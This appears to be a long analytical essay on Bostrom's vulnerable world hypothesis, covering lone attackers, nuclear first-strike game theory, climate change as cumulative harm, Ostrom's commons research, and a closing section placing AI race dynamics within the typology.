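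There is little evidence for the effect. Ćirković relies on the novel and on scholarship about totalitarian societies, and offers no data on real attackers. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo recruited most of its members in a democracy, from people who felt that their lives lacked purpose. Totalitarian states have produced a great deal of mass murder, but governments committed most of it, which is a different problem from attacks by individuals.

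Even if Ćirković is right and half of the residual would not exist without totalitarianism, ending totalitarianism would, by Bostrom's reasoning, cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The vicious circle would have to double the residual to raise the risk by a similar amount. Ćirković replies that even a partial reduction would provide more time. He also suspects that most Type-1 attacks would require some minimum number of people working together. If so, reducing the residual could help much more than Bostrom's figures suggest. Halving a large residual would leave about one thirty-second as many possible groups of five, and the remaining members would find it harder to meet.

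### Practical skill and the missing trend

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that skill and organization are bigger obstacles to making bioweapons than information and materials. Much of what skilled laboratory workers know is tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice and from colleagues and can't get from a written account. A project also needs an organization in which specialists cooperate and learn from their mistakes, and secrecy makes this difficult. These problems held back even well-funded government programmes.

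If she is right, the number of people who could read a dangerous paper is far higher than *n*. Sotos's 180,000 experienced authors might include only a few with the right combination of skills, and those few would still need a team. The argument also casts doubt on "moderately easy bio-doom", since five semi-skilled people are the sort of team she would expect to fail. But Bostrom asks only what would happen if such a technology existed, and kits, automation and AI systems that can coach a beginner often make difficult techniques routine. Her argument is therefore a strong reason to think that most present-day technologies are not Type-1, but a weaker reason to think that none ever will be.

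Robin Hanson raised a broader doubt in his 2018 post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology world were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and computer hacking. Hanson had not yet seen anyone produce a data series showing this trend for any of them.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or even 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg plotted a standard index of how lethal weapons are and found that it rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

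Sandberg's comparison suggests that money may not be what keeps individuals from having nuclear weapons. Nielsen estimates that one type of American hydrogen bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power, in 2023 dollars. The same energy bought as electricity would cost about $50,000. Destruction is already cheap for a state that has the material, factories and experts, but nearly everyone else is unable to get any of the three.

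Hanson's challenge is fair, and anyone who claims that the danger is steadily growing should answer it with data. It counts for less against the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) itself, because a black ball could arrive suddenly. In the easy nukes story, the number of people one person could kill would have stayed nearly flat until someone discovered the method, then jumped to the population of a city. The trend would also be flat if *n* had been growing while *s* stayed close to zero. More people now study the relevant science than ever before, so a single invention that made success easy would give the ability to far more people than it would have a century ago.

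## Testing for Type-2a: powerful actors with reasons to strike or to take the risk

A Type-2a vulnerability needs only two governments that can each devastate civilization and have a good reason to risk doing so. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that the United States alone has about 1,770 warheads deployed. The largest powers therefore probably have the ability already, so the test is mostly whether they have a good reason to risk using it.

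Bostrom's main example is "safe first strike", a world in which a state can expect to survive nearly unharmed if it launches a nuclear attack first, but may lose everything if it waits. He also considers states that could profit from conquest, and states that take a risk of disaster because a rival would take it anyway.

### A war that neither side wants

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could end up fighting only because each feared that the other would attack out of fear. In his best-known illustration, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

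Suppose that a state loses nothing if peace holds, 10 if it strikes first, and 100 if its rival strikes first. If the state thinks its rival will attack with probability *q*, it loses 100*q* on average by waiting and 10 for certain by striking, so it does better to strike when *q* is above 10 per cent. Now suppose the rival has what strategists call a secure second-strike capability, meaning that it could absorb any attack and still retaliate. If retaliation raises the loss from striking first to 90, the threshold rises to 90 per cent.

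Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". In terms of costs, it is

(striking first − peace) ÷ (suffering a first strike − peace)

If retaliation makes striking first as bad as suffering a first strike, the threshold is 100 per cent, and a state would gain nothing by striking even if it were certain of being attacked.

The formula also shows why crises are dangerous. If a state is losing a conventional war, not using nuclear weapons might now mean a loss of 8. Its threshold would then drop from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent if its rival can't retaliate, but only from 90 per cent to 89 per cent if the rival can.

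A low threshold makes false alarms dangerous too. Suppose the chance of an attack on a tense day is one in a thousand, and a warning system detects every real attack but gives a false alarm one day in 200. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is about 17 per cent. That is enough for leaders with a threshold of 10 per cent to strike, but not for those with a threshold of 90 per cent. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. It also describes a scare in 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

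Fear can also compound, which was Schelling's main concern. Suppose each of two governments sees a 1 per cent chance that the other wants war for its own reasons. Neither knows the other's threshold, the perceived risk of attack at which it would strike first, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. A peaceful rival with a threshold below 1 per cent would attack out of fear, which raises the danger to about 2 per cent. Rivals with thresholds below 2 per cent would then attack too, and so on, until war is certain. Real leaders probably wouldn't follow this chain to the end. But if each government knew that the other's threshold was above 50 per cent, the chain could not start.

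Some weapons lower the threshold even when their owner intends them as a deterrent. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviets could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, so the missiles would add little to American retaliation, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging. If they doubled the Soviet loss from such a strike to 200, the Soviet threshold would fall from 10 per cent to 5.

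### Submarines, silos and warning

According to Bostrom, strategists widely believe that both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability by the mid-1960s and that this made their rivalry more stable. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive nuclear attack in a crisis.

Missile submarines helped most, because hardly anyone thought an attacker could find and sink them all at once. The other methods had drawbacks. For a time the United States kept some nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was expensive and increased the risk of accidents. Hardened silos protect missiles on land, but a state with enough missiles in silos may also be able to destroy the other side's missiles. Mobile launchers are harder to hit, but the Soviet Union only began deploying them for long-range missiles in 1985.

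Bostrom imagines a world with a safe first strike by changing three technical facts. In that world, submarines are easy to track, and a nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a much wider radius. Missile launches are also very hard to detect, so the victim can't fire its own missiles before the attacker's arrive. An attacker could then destroy nearly all the weapons the victim could use to retaliate.

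Usually all three would have to change, because an attacker who misses even a small part of a large arsenal may lose several cities. If a country has five submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, there is still a 41 per cent chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can carry dozens of warheads. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that the attacker would also need to destroy all the silos and find all the mobile launchers, which China and Russia have but the United States does not. A working missile defence would reduce the number it had to destroy.

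The real Cold War may have been closer to Bostrom's imaginary one than most people realized. He quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that for a period the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. No attack followed, so being able to sink the submarines was not enough to cause a war. The Soviets still had other missiles, and the incentive to strike depends on what leaders believe about their forces as well as on the facts.

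### Better accuracy and better sensors

A "counterforce" attack targets an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that such attacks were becoming much more practical because states were losing the ability to protect and hide their arsenals. In their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent in 2017.

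A standard formula explains how the figure could rise so far. If an explosion destroys a silo within distance *R*, and half of all warheads land within distance *M* of their target, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

1 − 0.5^((*R*/*M*)²)

A 9 per cent chance corresponds to *R*/*M* of about 0.37 and a 90 per cent chance to about 1.8, so the ratio had to grow only fivefold. Making silos more fragile would increase *R*, and making missiles more accurate reduces *M*. Both raise the ratio, so accuracy has had much the same effect as the fragility that Bostrom imagined. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, an average of about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 odds and two at the 2017 odds.

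Weapons have also become harder to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press thought that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing would make this much easier, though still a major challenge. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets.

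Ellsberg's formula suggests a problem with Lieber and Press's advice. Better American counterforce makes an American first strike more damaging to Russia or China and weakens their retaliation, which lowers the threshold for striking first on both sides. Lieber and Press accept that improving counterforce might provoke arms races and lead countries to deploy weapons in dangerous ways, but they think American forces will acquire most of the capability anyway, because conventional war requires the same sensors and precise missiles.

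Recent work on submarines is more reassuring. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, assessed quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) points out that American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, so a campaign to find them would cost an enormous amount, with very uncertain results.

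A forecast covering decades is less reliable if AI greatly speeds up research. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, should finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. An opponent might find a weakness much faster than the navy could replace its submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might disable a country's command systems, leaving its submarines intact but without an order to fire. These are reasons to keep checking the forecast, but neither work identifies a submarine-detection method that Sanchez missed.

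The danger is greater for countries with smaller or less sophisticated forces. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Chinese strategists want forces that could withstand a comprehensive nuclear first strike and still retaliate, and that they increasingly worry about vulnerability. Still, a safe first strike against a country with a few dozen warheads might not reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. A Type-2a vulnerability therefore depends mostly on whether the *largest* arsenals can survive a first strike.

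### Gains from conquest

So far the only reason to attack has been fear. Bostrom also imagines a technology that makes a large nuclear attack profitable. Automated manufacturing might make raw materials far more valuable, or population growth might do the same for farmland. An attacker might also gain politically, because other countries would take its threats more seriously.

In the game, any gain from conquest reduces the loss from striking first. If conquest is worth 50 and the victim can retaliate, the loss falls from 90 to 40, and so does the threshold. If the victim can't retaliate, a loss of 10 becomes a gain of 40, and a purely selfish state would attack even if it were certain the victim was peaceful. This is worse than a safe first strike alone, because reassurance, which can calm a frightened state, has no effect on a greedy one.

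Many scholars think conquest is much less profitable than it used to be, because modern wealth lies largely in skills and trade, which are hard to seize. They see this as an important cause of peace, though Bostrom notes that the political scientist Peter Liberman disagrees. A nuclear attack is also a poor way to acquire land or factories, because it ruins much of what the attacker wants. The more plausible danger is that a technology makes conventional conquest profitable again and some of the resulting wars turn nuclear.

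### Taking a risk because a rival would

A state can also endanger civilization without attacking anyone, by taking a risk of disaster that falls on other people as well. This is called a risk externality. In one version of Bostrom's story about a bomb test that could ignite the atmosphere, the Americans go ahead only because they fear that Germany will. He thinks a race to build advanced AI could work the same way.

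Suppose two states can each try a new technology that has a 10 per cent chance of destroying both, whether one state tries it or both do. If destruction is a loss of 100 for each state, trying the technology carries an expected loss of 10. A state that holds back while its rival goes ahead faces the same danger and loses another 30 because the rival gets the technology first, so its expected loss is 40. A state therefore does better to try if it thinks the chance that its rival will try is above 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. Both states would be better off if neither tried, but each may go ahead if it can't verify that the other is holding back.

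The rest of the world bears the risk too. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so an American government that cared only about its own citizens would count only about one in 25 of the deaths. A government that counted every death would demand much stronger evidence of safety, but it might still join the race if it thought a more reckless rival would otherwise win.

One such gamble would not make devastation "extremely likely", but repeated gambles could. If states took 22 of them, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 90 per cent.

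### How much luck the Cold War needed

The Cold War is the only long test of how states behave with weapons like these. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) considered three routes to nuclear war over 66 years: a crisis that leads directly to it, an accident or false alarm, and a conventional war that escalates. He put the expected probability of nuclear war in that period above 50 per cent.

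A constant risk of just over 1 per cent a year would produce that result. The engineer Martin Hellman points out that if deterrence failed at 1 per cent a year, a child born today would have a less than even chance of living a normal lifespan without a nuclear war. If it failed at one in 100 million a year, he would accept the risk. An estimate can therefore be useful even if it is wrong by a factor of ten.

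President Kennedy later estimated that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. Both men took part in the decisions, so inside knowledge isn't enough to establish how likely war was.

Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, both scholars of international security, think the risk was always very low. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, because anyone can see that even a few surviving warheads would be a catastrophe. Mueller doubted that the weapons mattered so much, since leaders who remembered the Second World War did not want to repeat it. Both can read the near misses as evidence that people stop in time, while Lundgren and other pessimists attribute them to good luck.

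We can't tell from survival alone whether the yearly risk of nuclear war has been high or low. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk has been 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years since the first Soviet test is 46 per cent at the higher rate and 99 per cent at the lower. The lack of such a war so far should therefore reduce that person's confidence in the higher rate only from 50 per cent to about 32 per cent.

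Waltz's argument is strongest when calm leaders control the weapons, but such leaders did not always have sole control. Ellsberg wrote that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch American weapons extended several levels down the chain of command. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

Even if Lundgren is right, the Cold War doesn't show that nuclear weapons are a black ball. A better-than-even chance of war over 66 years is not "extremely likely", and some nuclear wars would kill far fewer than 1.2 billion people. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Lundgren's figure either, because however much luck the superpowers needed, they would have needed much more if submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect.

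### Why great powers leave recognized threats in place

Leaders have known about this danger since 1945, so ignorance can't explain why it remains. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to humanity. In the abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he concludes that whether states take such action against a given threat depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. Relations between the great powers matter this much because no world authority can act for humanity.

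In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) reports Sears's view that the great powers came to treat nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as threats that required extraordinary action. Sears thought they did not do so in the cases of international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, AI or biodiversity loss. Belfield doubts that the treaty against biological weapons should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also thinks the limits on missile defences were an excellent example of cooperation.

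The theory risks being circular, since great powers that act together have by definition agreed on something. It is more useful if we can observe the rivalry beforehand and use it to predict that cooperation will fail. The atomic case fits fairly well, because the Soviet Union and the United States were already rivals when they discussed international control in 1946, and neither would give up its bomb or programme first.

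*Existential security* (Sears, 2020) also argues that treating such threats as *national* security matters could make them worse. In the first-strike game, for example, each government can improve its position with weapons that lower its rival's threshold for striking. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) adds that states find a kind of stability in the familiar routines of deterrence, which makes them reluctant to change the system. It proposes "common security", in which great powers repair their relations and seek safety together.

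New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits, and no negotiations had begun by December.

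The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused to join the other two in talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

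The end of the treaty removes a limit on how many warheads each side can aim at the other's silos. It doesn't in itself create a safe first strike, since submarines are as hard to find as before. The Arms Control Association wants the five oldest nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Extra warheads would make missiles in silos more tempting targets. At a 90 per cent chance of success, an attacker who aims one warhead at a silo destroys 0.9 warheads on average if the missile inside carries one, and 2.7 if it carries three. The United States keeps about 1,930 warheads in storage, many of which it could load onto missiles and aircraft.

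## Testing for Type-2b: many small harms that add up

In a Type-2b vulnerability, billions of people together devastate civilization, though none of them could do it alone. Each does something slightly harmful that makes life a little cheaper or easier. The type includes violent cases such as the runaway mob, and perhaps a gradual loss of human influence to AI, but Bostrom's main example is an imaginary version of climate change.

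### Worse global warming

Bostrom turns the real problem into the imaginary one by changing several facts. The climate is several times as sensitive to greenhouse gases, so the world is heading for 15 or 20 °C of warming instead of about 3. Fossil fuel is more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and clean energy is more expensive and harder to develop. The gases build up for a long time with little visible effect, and then temperatures rise sharply. Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by reflecting sunlight) doesn't work.

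In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, estimated that if atmospheric carbon dioxide gradually doubled, the world would have warmed by about 1.8 °C when it reached that level, and very probably by between 1.2 and 2.4 °C. Bostrom's scenario would need roughly 9 °C of warming from the same doubling.

People would notice early that the climate was this sensitive. By 1960 the air contained about 13 per cent more carbon dioxide than before the industrial age. At 9 °C of warming per doubling, that would have meant about 1.6 °C of warming, when fossil-fuel carbon dioxide emissions were only about a quarter of what they are now. High sensitivity alone might therefore frighten governments into acting in time, so the scenario depends heavily on the delay.

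Bostrom admits that civilization could probably never have arisen on a planet with such a sensitive climate. Carbon dioxide was about ten times as concentrated in the Cambrian period as today, and with a climate that sensitive, the resulting heat would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life. He therefore suggests a more realistic version with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that are very potent greenhouse gases and hardly occur in nature. If industry had found far more uses for CFCs, and their effects on the climate had been dramatic but delayed, the Earth's history would have given no reassurance that the climate could withstand them.

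### Why actual warming is only an illustration

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected that current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100, or 2.6 °C if countries kept their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Health Policy Watch reports that the projection for current policies has fallen by about 1 °C since 2015.

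Warming of 2.8 °C would do enormous harm, but mainstream projections don't make 1.2 billion deaths extremely likely. Bostrom's economic threshold, a fall of more than 50 per cent from a level of output the world has already reached, is also a long way off. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year until 2100, it would be more than four times its present size. If warming left it half as large as it would otherwise have been, the loss would be huge, but the economy would still be more than twice as large as it is now.

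Some researchers doubt that current estimates are high enough. Kemp (2023) argues that many ecological threats seem worse the more we learn about them. His best evidence is how the IPCC's "reasons for concern", five indicators of how close the world is to dangerous climate change, have changed from one assessment to the next. This is a good reason not to rule out devastation, but a much weaker reason to think it *extremely likely*, which is what a black ball requires.

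### A gain of 1 per cent

Bostrom uses a simple model to show how small an incentive could lead people to cause a catastrophe together. In the model, almost everyone in the world can save a fraction *X* of their annual income by taking some private action. If half the world's people take it, the combined side effects devastate civilization.

Suppose *X* is 1 per cent, devastation costs each person half of a year's income, and four billion people have to take part. If we divide the harm equally among the participants, the part of her own loss that one person causes is

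0.5 ÷ 4,000,000,000 ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one ten-billionth of a year's income. Her gain is 80 million times as large. If she earns $20,000 a year, she saves $200 and costs herself about a four-thousandth of a cent. Bostrom's economic threshold is roughly ten times worse, since it means losing half of output for a decade, but her gain would still be eight million times her share of the harm.

Dividing the harm equally is a simplification, because in the model one person's choice matters only if it tips the share of people taking the action over one half. She has the strongest reason to hold back when each of *n* other people is as likely to take the action as not. The chance that her choice is decisive is then about √(2/(π*n*)), or one in 110,000 for eight billion people. Even then, her gain is more than 2,000 times her expected loss.

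Real emissions are similar. Every five years of emissions at the current rate add around 0.1 °C to peak warming, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The average person's yearly emissions therefore add about two trillionths of a degree.

The calculation changes if she cares about other people. Eight billion people lose half a year's income each, so each of the four billion participants causes a total loss of one year's income to save a hundredth of that. Anyone who weighted a stranger's loss at more than 1 per cent of her own would refuse.

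Bostrom doubts that enough people would. He thinks half the population may give in at a value of *X* below 1 per cent, which fits how little most people give to global charity. He acknowledges that people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to do good.

### Why more altruism rescues few cases

Suppose a great moral improvement doubled the temptation that people could resist, from 1 per cent of income to 2 per cent. Bostrom points out that this would prevent devastation only if the private gain fell between those figures. People would have resisted a smaller gain anyway, and they would still give in to a larger one.

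How often that happens depends on which gains are likely. If the gain could be anything from 0.1 to 100 per cent of income, with each tenfold range equally probable, the chance of it falling between 1 and 2 per cent is log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3, or 10 per cent, so the chance of devastation would fall from 67 to 57 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for halving the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom notes that slightly kinder people might still help indirectly, by supporting stronger institutions. This effect may be more important, because voting for a rule that binds everyone is different from following it alone. Even a selfish person could sensibly vote for a law that cost everyone 1 per cent of a year's income and saved everyone from losing half of it.

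### What a selfish government would do

A government can remove an incentive worth 1 per cent of income fairly cheaply. A fine of slightly more than 1 per cent of income is enough if the police catch every offender, or slightly more than 10 per cent if they catch one in ten.

A government may not want to stop its citizens from taking part. Suppose the harm rises steadily with the number of participants and falls equally on everyone, and each participant costs the world one year's income. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people bears 5 per cent of that cost, which is more than its citizen gains, so even a selfish government should stop her. If the country has only 0.5 per cent of the world's people, its share is less than she gains, and a selfish government should let her carry on.

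The break-even point is a population of about 80 million. Roughly 20 countries are larger than that, and about two thirds of humanity lives in them. If they all acted in their own interest and forbade the action, fewer than half the world's people would take part, and civilization would survive without a treaty. But if the action saved 10 per cent of income, only India and China would have reason to forbid it, and nearly two thirds of the world's people could continue taking part.

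Governments would have more reason to act if the devastation were more severe, and less if it were further in the future. A government that discounts future losses at 5 per cent a year counts a loss 50 years away at about one eleventh of its size. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023) finds that climate change will probably harm low-latitude countries most, although they have done the least to cause it. The governments that could prevent the most damage therefore bear less than their fair share of the harm, which also weakens their reason to act.

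Real warming is easier to deal with than the warming in Bostrom's model in one respect, which is that a partial cut in emissions is worth making. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver told Fortune (2026) that the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C limit is not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage. In the model, persuading a billion people to abstain achieves nothing if more than four billion others carry on.

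### Ozone and carbon

Governments have solved one global problem of this kind. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Every member of the United Nations later joined, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. Bostrom mentions this success but says the world's efforts on global warming don't inspire confidence that it could handle harder problems.

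Cost was probably the biggest difference between cutting CFCs and cutting carbon dioxide. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and, even if no other country joined, bring it benefits worth more than 60 times as much, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States was in the position of the large country in the model, which gains by acting alone. Hardly any government has thought it would gain by making deep cuts in carbon dioxide alone.

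Substitutes for CFCs were also much easier to find than substitutes for fossil fuels. Manufacturers replaced the CFCs in most spray cans with cheap hydrocarbons, and chemical companies developed other coolants for refrigerators. Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and the power stations, furnaces and vehicles that burn them last for years or decades.

Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply, so regulators could deal with factories rather than billions of refrigerator owners. Far more companies and countries produce fossil fuels, and some governments depend on the income. But fewer governments matter than this suggests, because G20 members, excluding the African Union, account for 76 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair.

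The harm to the ozone layer became visible suddenly, whereas warming is gradual and easy to confuse with ordinary variation in the weather. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. CFCs linger in the air for decades, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully only around 2066. Governments were lucky that the hole appeared while they could still prevent much worse damage.

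The treaty itself helped, because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out and set up a fund to help poorer members pay for the change. Some people cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. This supports Bostrom's view that slow, cumulative pollution can be controlled without stopping every polluter in advance.

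Climate agreements have probably helped, but much less. Growth in emissions slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. If countries fully met their current pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. The lowest path that UNEP considers still possible requires a cut of 45 per cent and would bring warming back to 1.5 °C by 2100.

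Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, said, "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions" (quoted in Shah (2026), *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap*). Countries can also leave climate agreements, and *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1 °C of the improvement in projected warming. Reversing each 0.1 °C later would require removing and permanently storing about five years' worth of the world's current carbon dioxide emissions, according to IIASA, a research institute near Vienna.

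The most encouraging trend is the falling cost of substitutes. UNEP reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. In Bostrom's model, cheaper clean energy lowers *X*. If *X* falls below zero, selfish people will stop polluting without any law or treaty, so cheaper substitutes can prevent the harm in many more cases than a modest increase in altruism can.

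### Ostrom's villages

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users of a shared resource had made and enforced their own rules, sometimes for centuries. She used them to challenge the idea that people will ruin a shared resource unless the state controls it or somebody owns it.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed a farmer to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Anyone could check this by counting cows. In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishermen had fought over the best fishing spots. They began drawing lots for starting places each September and moving along one place every day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. A man who stayed too long would meet the man whose turn it was, so the rule needed little other policing.

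Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions and that users could help change, and monitors who answered to the users. Penalties usually started small and grew with repeated offences. She also described groups that failed, including other Turkish fisheries, so her evidence shows that self-government is possible but not that it is the usual result.

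This is a strong reply to the claim that a shared resource always leads to ruin, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because the main cases in her book involved between 50 and 15,000 people and his model involves four billion. Villagers know one another, expect to go on living together and can see who is cheating. They can also keep outsiders off the pasture, but nobody can keep polluters from using the atmosphere.

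In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues listed obstacles to applying the local lessons globally, including the number of people, their cultural differences and the speed of change. Another obstacle is that people have only one planet to experiment with, so they can't learn from failures elsewhere as villages can. Ostrom still argued in 2009 that cities, regions and countries should cut emissions without waiting for a global agreement, partly because many of them would gain locally from cleaner air and lower fuel bills.

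That seems right for actual warming, where every cut in emissions helps. It would be much less reliable against "worse global warming", where people would see little harm until it was too late and the local benefits of cuts might not cover their cost. Like villagers, governments are few enough to know one another, but each would also have to control millions of its own citizens.

### A checklist for Type-2b

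1. Would a large share of the people able to do it still want to, for money, status or convenience, once they knew about the combined harm? If not, the danger belongs to another type.
2. How many people have to take part before the total harm reaches Bostrom's threshold, and is it extremely likely that so many will? Actual warming probably fails this test.
3. How much does each person gain, as a share of income, and could a substitute reduce that gain to nothing?
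4. Would the largest countries benefit from restraining their own citizens even if others did not? If not, the outcome depends on a treaty or on someone who can compel states to take part.
5. How many years will pass between clear evidence of harm and the point where it is too late to act? Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty. They signed their first climate treaty in 1992, and 34 years later it is still too soon to say that emissions have peaked.

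## Where AI risks fit in the typology

AI has no single place in the typology, because the types classify scenarios and AI could play a part in many of them. The same system could cause a disaster of any type, depending on why people built or released it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate four ways a disaster could begin, none of which requires a machine that is conscious or hates anyone. An AI system may act in ways its developers didn't intend, people may misuse a system that works as designed, an organization may be careless, or competitors may use systems before they are safe.

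AI risks from misuse usually fall under Type-1, and those from competition under Type-2. Risks from carelessness and unintended behaviour are harder to classify. For those, it helps to ask whether developers would have made the same mistake if they could have relied on one another.

### The race to launch first

Bostrom puts one AI risk in Type-2a. In a note, he describes a leading developer who must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks. The AI could then devastate civilization without anyone intending it, whereas developers with a binding agreement would have waited.

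*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

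Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*)

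or zero if μ is at least *en*.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and sets its safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to complete safety. At that level, the runner-up would gain nothing by reducing its own safety to overtake the leader. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case when μ is 2.

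| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 per cent | 19 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 2 | 1 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 per cent | 44 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

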